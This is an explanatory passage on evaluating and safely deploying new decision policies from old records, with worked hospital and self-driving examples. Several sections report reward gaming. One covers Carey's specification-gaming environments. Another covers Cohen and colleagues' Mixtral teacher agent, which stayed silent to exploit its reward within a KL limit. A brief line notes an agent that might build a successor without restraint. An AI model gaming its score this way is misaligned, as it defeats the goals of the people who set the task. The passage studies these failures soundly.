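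Better predictions do not remove the problem. Jiang and Li proved that, without assumptions about how the current situation summarises the past, the variance of any unbiased estimator has a lower bound that includes the squared products of the weights. Even with perfect predictions, a doubly robust estimator can at best reach that bound.

Some estimators avoid the long products by weighting situations instead of whole runs. Each weight is a ratio comparing how often the candidate and the incumbent would reach a situation and take a certain action there. The estimators pool records from different histories that lead to the same situation. Liu and colleagues showed that the variance then grows at most with the square of the number of decisions, if the ratios are bounded and known. In a simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the variance of these ratios rose only from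 0.13 to 6.28 as runs lengthened from 4 decisions to 64, while the variance of the whole-run weights grew geometrically. In one of Liu and colleagues' two-decision examples, however, weighting situations gave a higher variance than ordinary importance sampling, 0.32 compared with 0.23.

The method also assumes that the recorded situation contains everything about the past that affects the future. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) notes that without this assumption, the variance of general methods usually grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

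*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) gives a small example of what can go wrong. An agent moves along one of two lanes that look identical. It can continue in its lane or pass through a gate that puts it in a known lane. The first "continue" leads to an unknown lane, and the final reward depends on which lane the agent finishes in. The candidate always continues, so its performance depends on that first move. The incumbent takes every action with probability at least 1/6, but its choices depend on which gate it last used. Once it uses a gate, the rest of the run contains no information about the first move.

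| Decisions per run | Logged runs needed | Live runs of the candidate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43 | 7 |
| 12 | 1,110 | 7 |
| 24 | 143,982 | 7 |

These numbers give a 90% chance of evaluating the candidate correctly. Jajoo proved that no estimator can avoid the exponential growth in the number of logged runs needed, even if it is given the incumbent's probabilities and complete models of the two possible environments. The result is a worst case, but it shows that giving every action a reasonable probability is not enough to rule out this growth.

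Developers can slow the growth by proposing smaller changes. If the hospital's candidate gave B to 20% of patients, the mean squared weight would be 1.11 after one decision and 1.7 after five, but still about 190 after fifty. Developers can also use a surrogate outcome, such as a blood test after a month instead of survival after five years. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* warns that the assumptions behind surrogates are strong and can be hard to verify.

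A live trial avoids the weights. It may still need many runs, because methods that save data when the two policies agree stop helping in long runs. Policies that agree on 90% of decisions will agree on 20 in a row only 12% of the time. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) shows that in long runs its estimators become no better than simply comparing averages.

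### Disasters too rare to appear in the records

If a disaster has probability p in each case, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. If none occurs, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/n, known as the *rule of three*.

Showing that the candidate causes at most one death in 100,000 cases therefore takes about 300,000 cases without a death. Using the hospital's old records takes even more cases. If treatment A never kills anyone and B might, the hospital needs about 270,000 patients who received B, which means about 2.7 million records in total.

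In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, made the same calculation for self-driving cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a car's death rate is no higher, its developers need

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Even cars twice as safe as human drivers would have a 78% chance of at least one death over that distance, and would then fail.

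A test that tolerates some deaths needs much more driving. Cars that are 20% safer than people would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving they are safer. If they are only 5% safer, they would have to drive 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock mention that a non-inferiority test could need fewer miles. By their formula, allowing a death rate up to 20% above the human one would cut the 11 billion to about 2.8 billion, because it doubles the gap between the cars' true rate and the limit.

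More common events provide evidence sooner. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the failure-free distance for injuries is 3.9 million miles. For reported crashes, it is 1.6 million. Driverless cars have since driven enough miles for comparisons of crash rates, such as *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers. But fewer crashes imply fewer deaths only if the crashes are no more deadly. A car with half as many crashes, each three times as likely to kill, would cause 50% more deaths.

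Kalra and Paddock also recommend simulations and tests of selected dangerous scenarios. These can produce thousands of emergencies that would take years to occur on the road. But developers need to know how often each emergency occurs and how realistic the simulation is to turn the results into a death rate. Kalra and Paddock conclude that some uncertainty will remain even with these methods, and that small pilot deployments may be essential.

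### Losses with no known limit

The rule of three can give an upper bound on how often a disaster happens, but not on the average loss it causes if nobody knows how bad it could be. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 million points lowers a candidate's average return by 10 points, but 1,000 records have a 99.9% chance of containing no such loss.

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, established that no statistical method can solve this problem without some restriction on the possible losses. The reasoning is short:

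1. Take a test that approves bad candidates at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution of their returns.
2. Take a good candidate and add a disaster so unlikely that the records will almost certainly not contain it, but so costly that the candidate becomes bad on average.
3. The test must reject the altered candidate at least 95% of the time.
4. The records of the two candidates almost always look the same, so the test must reject the good candidate about as often.

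Zhu and Duchi (2026) state in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* that such a test can approve any good candidate with probability at most δ. With δ at 5%, it does no better than approving candidates at random 5% of the time, however many records it has. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the equivalent result for confidence intervals, which must have infinite expected length if outcomes are unbounded in both directions.

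Many methods therefore assume a known minimum and maximum, as *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency* (Romano and Wolf, 2000) does. But a lower bound on average return needs only a known minimum. If returns cannot fall below zero, an unseen extreme value can only mean the candidate is better than it looks, so the capped bound of Thomas and colleagues needed no upper limit on the weighted returns.

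An upper bound on average harm requires the opposite, a known maximum. Zhu and Duchi mention that their tests could be used to show that average revenue exceeds a target or that average spending stays within a budget. With no limit on individual bills, the tests can do only the first. They could show that average spending exceeds the budget, but not that it stays within it.

Exact guarantees now need much less data when the minimum possible return is known. In 2005 the statistician Norbert Gaffke proposed a bound calculated by adding a zero to the list of returns, averaging the list many times with random weights, and taking the 5th percentile of those averages. In 2026 Vlassis and Thomas gave the first proof that the bound is valid for every sample size. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) showed that, for outcomes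 between 0 and 1, the resulting interval is as narrow in large samples as the one from the normal approximation.

Gaffke's method gives a lower bound of about 57.5% when applied to the hospital's 1,000 weighted returns. The exact bound from the empirical Bernstein inequality was 42%, and the normal approximation gave 57%. The hospital would still have to keep the incumbent, but because of the weights rather than because it wanted an exact guarantee.

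If losses have no natural limit, developers can assume that losses become rare quickly enough as they get larger. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) reduces the influence of extreme values and gives guarantees for some such distributions. The confidence level then depends on an assumption that developers cannot confirm from the records, because it concerns losses larger than any recorded. A separate limit on how often disasters happen avoids this assumption, because a probability always lies between 0 and 1.

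### More situations than records

Thirty yes-or-no facts about a patient define more than a billion possible situations. No hospital could collect enough records for each one. SPIBB needed millions of visits per state-action pair even on a 25-state grid. Developers therefore use *function approximation*, which uses a formula to predict the value of a situation from its features.

Even a formula of the right form can require an exponential number of records. Suppose a patient's expected future return is always proportional to a score, and each record covers a single step from a patient with a score of 1. Under the candidate, these patients move to a score of 2 at the next stage, and no records show what happens to them after that. But the formula implies that their expected return is then twice that of a patient with a score of 1 at the same stage.

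To evaluate the candidate, a program starts at the last stage and works backwards. It doubles its estimate at every step, and any error doubles too. After ten steps the error is 1,024 times as large. If outcomes at the last stage have a standard deviation of 0.5, limiting the final deduction to eight points takes

(1.645 × 0.5 × 1,024 / 0.08)² ≈ 110 million records

of the last stage. Each further decision multiplies this number by four. No other method could do much better with the same records, because only the last stage contains any information about the size of the rewards.

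This exponential lower bound holds even though the formula has the right form and the records can determine its one unknown number at every stage. The missing condition is *Bellman completeness*, which requires that if a program works back one decision from any version of the formula, the result still fits the formula. In the example, this works only if the program starts with the correct values. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* explains that such failures can be hard to notice because, without completeness, two predictions can agree on all the recorded data and disagree about unrecorded situations.

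The survey recommends fitting the formula to part of the data and using the rest to check whether its predictions at successive stages are consistent. This can reveal a poor formula, but the one in the example would pass because it fits every recorded patient. Developers would need reliable outside knowledge about patients with a score of 2, or live runs that reach them. If the candidate's total return also has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 106 live runs would give the same precision as the 110 million records.

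### Checking the data before deployment

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* also proposes two checks for deciding whether to deploy a policy learned from old records. The *coverage check* tests whether the records contain enough of the situations and actions that the policy would produce. It uses three measures. The first is the *effective sample size*, which is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would provide as much information as the weighted ones. The second is the 99th percentile of the weights, and the third is *leverage*, which is high when a record has few others like it.

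The survey illustrates the check with a random incumbent on a 10-by-10 grid and 30 decisions per run:

| Measure | Required | 5,000 old runs | After adding 200 live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | At least 200 | 74 | 312 |
| 99th percentile of weights | At most 30 | 115 | 21 |
| 95th percentile of leverage | At most 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

The 200 extra runs came from the candidate, with some random actions added. They help because they show the situations the candidate actually reaches, but collecting them means letting the candidate act before it has passed any test.

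The survey calls the thresholds practical defaults, and they have no error rate. For example, the hospital's 1,000 records have an effective sample size of 1,000/8.11, or about 123, so they fail the coverage check. Yet the doubly robust bound from the same records was 62%, enough to approve the candidate. With 1,700 records the hospital would pass the check, but ordinary importance sampling would still usually fail to prove an improvement. The check is useful as a warning that the data may be too thin, but it cannot replace the safety test.

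The next check, the *certificate check*, uses an upper bound on how far a policy falls short of the best possible one. In the grid example this bound is 0.12, below the tolerance of 0.15, so the candidate could be deployed under the survey's criterion. But this does not show that the candidate is at least as good as the incumbent. If the incumbent were only 0.05 short of the best policy, the candidate could be as much as 0.07 worse and still pass. To support the rule with a margin of zero, the certificate would have to be no larger than the incumbent's shortfall, which developers would need to estimate separately.

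### A world that changes

More data can make a wrong answer look more certain if conditions have changed. Suppose the hospital treats 1,000 patients a year, and B's success rate starts at 70% but falls by five points a year as bacteria become resistant. Collecting 2,200 records takes 2.2 years. By then B succeeds 59% of the time, slightly less often than A, so the candidate is worse than the incumbent. But B's average over the whole period is 64.5%, which makes the candidate look 3.6 points better. A much larger hospital could find this improvement with 95% confidence even though it no longer exists.

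Using only the last six months of records would reduce this bias but leave just 500 patients, raising the standard error of importance sampling from 7.2 points with 1,000 records to 10.2. *Online V-Learning with Adaptive Longitudinal Data* (2026) describes estimators for long runs that assume *time homogeneity*, meaning that the same action in the same situation has the same probable effects at every stage. That assumption lets them combine records from different times, but it fails if a treatment gradually stops working.

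The standard can also change during a test, and Kalra and Paddock call human performance a "moving target". US road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. At that pace, the rate would be about 0.80 by the end of a 12.5-year test. A car that had just proved it could match the 2013 rate might then be more dangerous than human drivers.

Testing both policies at the same time reduces this problem, because a change that affects both equally does not favour either. It still cannot guarantee that the result will last. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommend regulation that plans for new evidence, with pilot studies, scheduled reviews and safety requirements that officials can revise.

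The hospital could similarly keep assigning 10% of patients to the incumbent after approving the candidate. It would then have current data on both policies and could detect when the candidate stopped being better. While the eight-point advantage lasted, about 0.8 more treatments per 100 patients would fail than if every patient were assigned to the candidate.

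## What the new system cannot learn from the incumbent

Suppose a third treatment, C, succeeds 90% of the time, but the hospital's incumbent never prescribes it. A system that learns only from the incumbent's records cannot discover that C is the best of the three.

An *inherited blind spot* is a gap in the incumbent's experience or records that the new system takes over along with the data. Some blind spots arise because the incumbent never tried an action, and others because its records leave out an outcome or measure it badly. A safety method can also create one by keeping the new system close to a policy that people already trust.

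### Actions the incumbent never took

More records from the same incumbent do not help. With unlimited data, SPIBB would give B to every patient and reach a success rate of 70%, but it would keep the incumbent's zero probability of giving C. The cap that Prinster and colleagues place on probability ratios also excludes C, because any multiple of zero is zero. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues observe in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) that methods that learn from a fixed set of records implicitly require the incumbent to have explored enough.

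SPIBB's looser variant can add to the gap because it may stop using a rarely used treatment after a few bad results, and later records will contain no evidence that could correct the mistake. Laroche and colleagues accept that it may be better to keep trying such actions if the policy will learn from several batches of data.

There is a good reason to exclude untried actions, though. Suppose the hospital has also never used treatment D, which is usually fatal. It has no records on either C or D, so it cannot tell which one is dangerous. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high rewards forever and another to low rewards forever, and an agent that has tried neither cannot tell which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result here without outside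 help or further assumptions. The hospital avoids D by refusing both treatments, but it also gives up C's extra 20 points over B.

### An error that is safe for benefits and dangerous for harms

Importance sampling can still produce an estimate for a candidate that uses C, but the estimate will be too low. Suppose the candidate gives B to half the patients and C to the other half. Each record of B then has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each record of A has a weight of zero. The 70 successes with B give an estimate of 70 × 5 / 1,000 = 35%, but the candidate's true success rate is 80%. The estimate is 45 points too low because the method counts the successes that C would have produced as zero.

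This error is safe when the outcome being measured is a benefit. Thomas and colleagues proved that if returns cannot be negative, leaving out the runs that the incumbent could never produce can only lower the expected estimate. A valid lower bound on the expected estimate is therefore also a valid lower bound on the candidate's performance. The hospital would wrongly reject this candidate, but this error would not lead it to approve a bad one.

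The same error is dangerous when the outcome is a harm. Suppose A and B each cause a severe reaction in 4% of patients, and C causes a severe reaction in 20%.

| | Estimate from the records | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's successes | 35% | 80% |
| Candidate's severe reactions | 2% | 12% |

The incumbent's rate of severe reactions is 4%. The candidate's rate appears to be 2% but would actually be 12%. With enough records, even an upper confidence bound on the candidate's rate would fall below 4%, and the hospital would approve the candidate.

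The hospital can prevent this by assuming the worst about every untried action. It knows that the candidate gives C to 50% of patients, so it should add 50 percentage points to the 2% estimate. It could instead estimate a benefit, the share of patients who have no severe reaction, and subtract that from 100%. Both methods give 52%, so the candidate fails.

Some techniques that make estimates more precise remove the protection even when the outcome is a benefit. Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight, which here is 500 instead of 1,000, so its estimate is 70%. In effect, it assumes that C works as well as B. If C succeeded only 10% of the time, the candidate's true rate would be 40%, yet the hospital could still approve it with great confidence. A doubly robust estimator would use a model's prediction for C, and there would be no records to correct that prediction. Before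 using either method, the hospital should check that the candidate takes only actions the incumbent has some chance of taking in the same situation.

### Outcomes missing from the records

Even a treatment with thousands of records can have effects that nobody recorded. Suppose the hospital records whether patients have recovered after a week, but not whether they relapse later. Relapses reduce the lasting success rate to 57% for A and 52% for B. The original candidate, which gives B to 90% of patients, still beats the incumbent by 69% to 61% on the recorded score. But its lasting success rate is 52.5%, compared with 56.5% for the incumbent, and more one-week records would make the hospital more confident in the mistaken conclusion that the candidate is better.

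A search for the highest recorded score tends to find such gaps, even without any intent to exploit them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. When resources are limited, maximising a score that includes only some of the things people care about can, in plausible settings, be arbitrarily bad for the rest. For example, a hospital program could raise the one-week recovery rate by moving nurses away from follow-up visits, and the resulting harm would not appear in its score.

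Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested programs in three simple environments, using a score that differed from the real goal. All three programs scored well but did badly at the real goal. In one environment, a car had to reach a finish line but was scored on how far right it was, so it stayed on the right-hand hill. In another, a hopping robot was scored on leaning forward, and it fell over. In a pinball game, the program trapped the ball between two bumpers, which earned points in a way the designer did not want.

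A human incumbent may have avoided such behaviour for reasons nobody recorded, and a test based on the recorded score does not count that in the incumbent's favour. The hospital could record relapse by contacting a random sample of patients after six months.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

If nobody can list everything that might go wrong, developers can instead limit how far the new system departs from behaviour that has been acceptable so far. Jessica Taylor proposed one way to do this, the *quantilizer*, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a program that starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by score. The program then picks at random from, say, the top 10% instead of always taking the best.

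Like a cap on probability ratios, a 0.1-quantilizer limits even harms that nobody listed, because it can increase their expected cost at most tenfold. Suppose a trader is equally likely to make any of 1,000 trades. The most profitable one would crash the market, at an unrecorded cost of 1,000, and the others have no unrecorded cost.

| Method | Chance of a crash | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
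| Imitate the trader | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1% | 10 |
| Always take the most profitable trade | 100% | 1,000 |

The quantilizer is better than imitation here only if it raises the expected recorded profit by more than 9, in the same units as the hidden cost. *When to use quantilization* explains that imitation is otherwise the better choice. The argument also depends on the assumption that people may forget to include some failures in the score, but will not leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

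Taylor proved that no method has a better worst-case guarantee than quantilization when actions may be much worse than their scores suggest but not much better. Carey showed that this result does not hold if the hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. In that case, only pure imitation has any guarantee. For example, a trader might do something valuable that the score ignores, and a quantilizer could discard it because it ranks too low.

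Carey's experiments gave mixed support to the idea. Quantilizers beat the score-maximising programs in all three environments. But they did somewhat worse than plain imitation with the car and in pinball, the only environment where the theory offered a guarantee. They clearly beat imitation only with the hopping robot, when they learned from the top 1% of demonstrations.

MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers depend heavily on the choice of trusted distribution and do badly in repeated games. Over a series of decisions, the ratios between the program's probabilities and the trusted person's multiply, as importance weights do. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and the trusted person takes each with a probability of 1%. That person causes the disaster once in a million runs. A program that quantilizes each decision separately could make each action ten times as likely,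 and so cause the disaster once in a thousand runs. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions by including a penalty in the reward, and gives an efficient algorithm to compute the resulting policy.

A limit on departures also restricts good ones. A quantilizer based on the hospital's incumbent would never choose C.

### When the trusted policy is an imitation

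Developers of language models commonly use a related limit. They train a model to earn a high score while restricting its *KL divergence* from a base model. To calculate the divergence, they divide the new model's probability of giving a response by the base model's, take the logarithm, and average over the new model's responses. If the base model takes an action 1% of the time and the new one always takes it, the divergence is ln(100), or about 4.6.

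If the base policy never takes an action, no finite budget allows the new policy to take it. Cohen and colleagues point out that this protection weakens when the base policy is a model that imitates the people developers trust. A careful imitator cannot be certain what those people would do in a situation it has never seen. It might give a 1% probability to something they would never do, and the new policy could then make that action certain by using 4.6 nats of its budget.

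Their main theorem shows that more training data may do little to solve this. It concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable theory of how people behave and gives simpler theories more weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any theory that fits the records.
2. Create a second theory that makes the same predictions until some new kind of event happens, and then predicts that people will pursue the highest score.
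3. Both theories fit the past equally well, because the event has never happened. No amount of past data can favour the first.
4. If describing the change takes 10 extra bits, the second theory keeps at least 1/1,024 of the first one's weight.
5. When the event happens, a new policy can switch to pursuing the score at a cost of about ln(1,024), or 6.9.

With more data, the simplest unprecedented events are more complex, so the switch can require more KL divergence. But the amount required grows extremely slowly, so extra data does little to make a larger KL budget safe.

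Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model that was close to the state of the art at the time. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it for positive feeling in a simulated student's replies. The agent learned to say nothing. The student often said nothing in return, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its KL budget in the first few turns, and staying silent after that used very little more.

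An agent with a total budget of 10 can always do something that the base model would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations included a teacher who kept ignoring a student. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the base model's teaching better than the trained agent's in 85% of cases when the agent's budget was 10, and in 89% when it was 20.

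The experiment supports the claim that an agent can amplify simple behaviour that people would not show. It does not test whether the highest-scoring policies are usually simple, which must also be true for the theorem to explain real failures. The problem is also smaller when the incumbent is a program, because developers can compute its probabilities instead of estimating them. They would still have to decide whether to trust the incumbent in situations it has never faced.

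How much harm an agent can do within a KL limit depends on the errors in its score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if very large errors are common enough, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high score despite a KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model. If large errors are rare enough, relaxing the penalty leads to real improvement. Large errors appeared to be rare enough in the reward models they measured, but they warn that this may not hold for future ones.

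*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a more direct form of caution to systems that generate several responses and choose the one with the highest score. It subtracts a penalty from the scores of responses that look unusual for the base model. Choosing the best of 10 already resembles a 0.1-quantilizer, since it makes no response more than 10 times as likely as under the base model. The penalty further discourages responses that exploit errors in the score, but an unusually good answer may be penalized too.

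### Trying something new on a budget

The hospital can learn about C directly only if somebody receives it. Suppose it gives C to a random 1% of its next 10,000 patients and treats the rest as before. Under the incumbent, about 61 of those 100 patients would have been treated successfully. If C never works, the hospital loses those 61 successes, out of about 6,100 in total. If C works 90% of the time, the hospital gains about 29 successes.

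One hundred results are enough to show that C is better. With 90 successes, even the simple Hoeffding bound gives a 95% lower limit of 78%, above the 61% for the incumbent and the 70% for B. If the hospital then gave C to everyone, it would take about 210 patients to gain as many successes as the trial had put at risk. A smaller improvement would take more patients to prove. If C succeeded 70% of the time, the same bound would be about 58%, below the incumbent's 61%, so the hospital would keep the incumbent.

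The trial can also satisfy the rule before anyone has tried C. A policy that uses the incumbent for 99% of patients and C for 1% must succeed at least 0.99 × 61% = 60.4% of the time, however bad C is. A hospital that allows a margin of one percentage point could approve this policy immediately, but a hospital that allows no loss could not, and would have to get its evidence about C from elsewhere.

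*Conservative exploration* turns this allowance into a running budget. Its version for single decisions is known as the *conservative bandit*. Daoudi and colleagues require the following at every point during learning, with high probability:

total expected return so far ≥ (1 − α) × what the incumbent would have earned

Before each run, the program makes a pessimistic estimate of the result of using a new policy. If the total might fall below the limit, it runs the incumbent instead. With α at 1%, the hospital could first try C on its 100th patient, and then on one in every hundred as long as it assumed C was worthless. As successes accumulated, the estimate would rise and the hospital could try C more often.

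Daoudi and colleagues proved that their algorithm keeps to this limit while it learns, and that the performance it loses by falling back on the incumbent grows only logarithmically with the number of runs. But the algorithm uses old runs to evaluate new policies, and the proof assumes that the policies overlap enough. For a treatment that nobody has tried, the hospital has to rely on the worst-case calculation.

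That calculation is reassuring only if the worst case is tolerable. The loss is limited to 61 successes only if C can do nothing worse than fail. If C could be fatal, the trial might kill 100 people, and even if all 100 patients survived, we would know only that the death rate was below about 3%. The budget also limits the total loss but not the harm to each person who receives C.

### Asking for help

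When a mistake could be irreversible, an agent can ask a *mentor*, a person or trusted program that shows it what to do. Cohen and colleagues suggest using a more cautious imitator, which keeps several plausible theories of the mentor's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one theory predicts treatment A with certainty, while another gives A a 70% chance and D a 30% chance. The imitator gives A 70% and D zero, and it asks for help in the remaining 30% of cases. If the true theory is among those it keeps, staying close to this imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the mentor. When the paper appeared, nobody had a practical way to build such an imitator for a large language model.

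The agent cannot ask for help with every decision forever, but stopping too early is dangerous. Even a 99.9% chance of avoiding disaster in each decision leaves less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving 10,000 of them. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that in the worst case, over a long series of decisions, any algorithm must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause an irreparable error.

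If the mentor's behaviour is regular enough for a program to learn, and advice about one case is nearly as good for similar cases, both the extra risk compared with the mentor and the rate of questions can fall towards zero. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to agents that must also earn high rewards in environments where some errors are permanent. But learning may be extremely slow. Based on the growth rate in their bound, halving the guaranteed average shortfall takes about 4 million times as many decisions when 10 numbers describe each situation.

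A mentor can also introduce the agent to treatments that are missing from the records. In the 2025 paper, the agent's target is the mentor's performance, so a mentor who uses C well can lead the agent to use it too. A mentor with the same habits as the incumbent would not introduce the missing treatments.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) makes this dependence on mentors explicit. Its agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is a large number. After a long period of high rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. It gives control to a mentor whenever the expected value of its best plan falls to −1 or below. If L is 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −L forever is enough to make it do so. The agent also follows mentors at random times to learn from them, but less and less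 often.

Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also proved that if L is large enough, the agent's own plans will never cause a given kind of event before a mentor has caused it, provided a short program can recognise the event. No computer could run the method exactly, and they warn that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint.

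The guarantee applies to good events as well as bad ones. With a large enough L, the agent would not prescribe C until a mentor had done so, and raising L further could mean waiting for many such examples. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more adventurous mentors if developers can establish that they are safe. To establish this for a mentor who prescribes C, the hospital would need evidence about C from outside its own records.

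## Measuring human decision-makers as the incumbent

So far, the hospital's incumbent policy has assigned treatments with known probabilities, such as giving B to exactly 10% of patients. When doctors choose the treatments, nobody knows these probabilities, and each doctor may follow a different policy. The economist Mullainathan describes the same problem in criminal courts, where different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently and a single judge's decisions vary from day to day.

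The doctors' average result is still easy to measure. If 610 of their 1,000 patients recovered, their success rate was about 61%, however they made their decisions. It is harder to use their records to estimate how a candidate would have done, because importance weights require the probability of each choice the doctors made and a record of everything that influenced both their choices and the outcomes.

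### Estimating the doctors' policy

In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) replace the unknown probabilities with observed frequencies. If doctors gave a drug to 30 of the 100 recorded patients in some situation, the estimated probability is 30%. SPIBB then copies these estimates wherever it has too few records to justify a change.

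Because the estimates may be wrong, the guarantee is weaker. The allowed loss ζ grows by

2R/(1 − γ) × √((3SA + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / 2N)

R is the largest reward for a single step and N is the number of recorded runs. As before, S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and γ is the discount factor. The user chooses δ′, and the total error rate rises by 2δ′.

In the earlier grid with 25 states and 4 actions, if R/(1 − γ) is 1 and δ′ is 0.01, keeping the extra loss to 0.1 takes about 64,000 runs. This adds little to the millions of visits that SPIBB's own guarantee needs for each choice it changes. But N counts runs, not decisions, so a hospital can't reduce this loss by recording the same patients more often.

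Simão and colleagues tested the method on a simulated helicopter, using 1,000 sets of records of each size. They estimated the incumbent's probabilities either with a neural network or from records of similar situations. The table shows how often SPIBB's new policy beat the true incumbent.

| Incumbent's probabilities | 3,000 recorded steps | 10,000 recorded steps |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 93% | 99% |
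| Estimated by a neural network | 58% | 97% |
| Estimated from similar situations | 51% | 93% |

With the smaller data sets, a fairly reliable method failed more than 40% of the time when it used an estimate of the incumbent. The softer version of SPIBB did better, beating the incumbent 76% of the time with the neural network's estimates.

The theorem also assumes that the records come from one policy that depends only on the recorded situation. Suppose two doctors treat equal numbers of patients, and each patient needs two doses. One doctor always gives A twice and the other always gives B twice. Both succeed 70% of the time, but mixing the drugs succeeds only 30% of the time. Fitting a single policy to the pooled records would produce one that picks A or B at random for each dose, which would mix the drugs for half the patients and succeed only 50% of the time. A candidate with a 60% success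 rate would beat this imaginary incumbent despite being worse than both doctors.

The hospital can avoid this mistake by using the doctors' observed success rate of 70% as the standard. It can also record the previous dose as part of the situation, which would show that neither doctor ever mixes the drugs.

### When sicker patients get the stronger drug

Doctors also use information that never reaches the records, such as how ill a patient looks. This creates *hidden confounding*, where an unrecorded factor affects both the treatment and the outcome.

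Suppose a hospital has 500 mild cases and 500 severe ones. Doctors give a strong drug to 20% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe cases, and a standard drug to the rest.

| Successes | Mild cases | Severe cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard drug | 360 of 400 (90%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 410 of 500 (82%) |
| Strong drug | 95 of 100 (95%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 335 of 500 (67%) |

The strong drug works better for both kinds of patient, but looks 15 points worse overall because the patients who receive it are sicker.

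Now suppose a candidate would give everyone the standard drug. If the records don't include severity, the doctors appear to choose each drug half the time. Each patient who received the standard drug has a weight of 2, and the estimate is 410 × 2 / 1,000 = 82%. The doctors' own success rate is 74.5%, so the candidate seems clearly better, but its true success rate is 70%. More records of the same kind would not correct the error.

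If the hospital had recorded severity, it could have used weights of 1.25 for mild cases and 5 for severe ones. The estimate would then be (360 × 1.25 + 50 × 5) / 1,000 = 70%, which is correct.

Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, discusses a similar pattern in intensive care. Patients were more likely to die if they started vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, when they were already on high doses of another such drug. Rimawi attributes this to how ill these patients were when they started it, not to the exact timing.

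When the missing factor is unknown, a *sensitivity analysis* replaces the single estimate with a range. The analyst assumes a limit on how far hidden information could have changed a patient's odds of getting the standard drug. In the records those odds are 1 to 1. If hidden information could change them by a factor of up to 2, each patient's true probability of getting the standard drug was between 1/3 and 2/3, so each weight is between 1.5 and 3.

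To find the lowest possible success rate, the analyst gives each of the 90 failures the largest weight, 3, and adjusts the weights of the successes so that all the weights still total 1,000. The lowest rate is 1 − (90 × 3) / 1,000 = 73%. To find the highest possible rate, the analyst gives the failures the smallest weight instead.

| Largest change in the odds | Candidate's possible success rate |
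|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| 1.5 times | 77.5% to 85% |
| 2 times | 73% to 86.5% |
| 4 times | 55% to 88.75% |

The candidate is guaranteed to match the doctors' 74.5% only if hidden information changed the odds by a factor of no more than about 1.8. In this example the true factor was 4. A real analysis would also have to widen the ranges to allow for chance. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) explain in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* that Kallus and Zhou (2021) use ranges of this kind to search for new policies.

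The records cannot show how large the factor is. Doctors can help by saying what they consider when choosing a drug, but someone still has to decide how large the factor could plausibly be.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial have to predict what each one would do if released. If a judge jails someone, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. Mullainathan cites a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues as evidence that judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones. Researchers must account for the missing outcomes to reach a conclusion like that.

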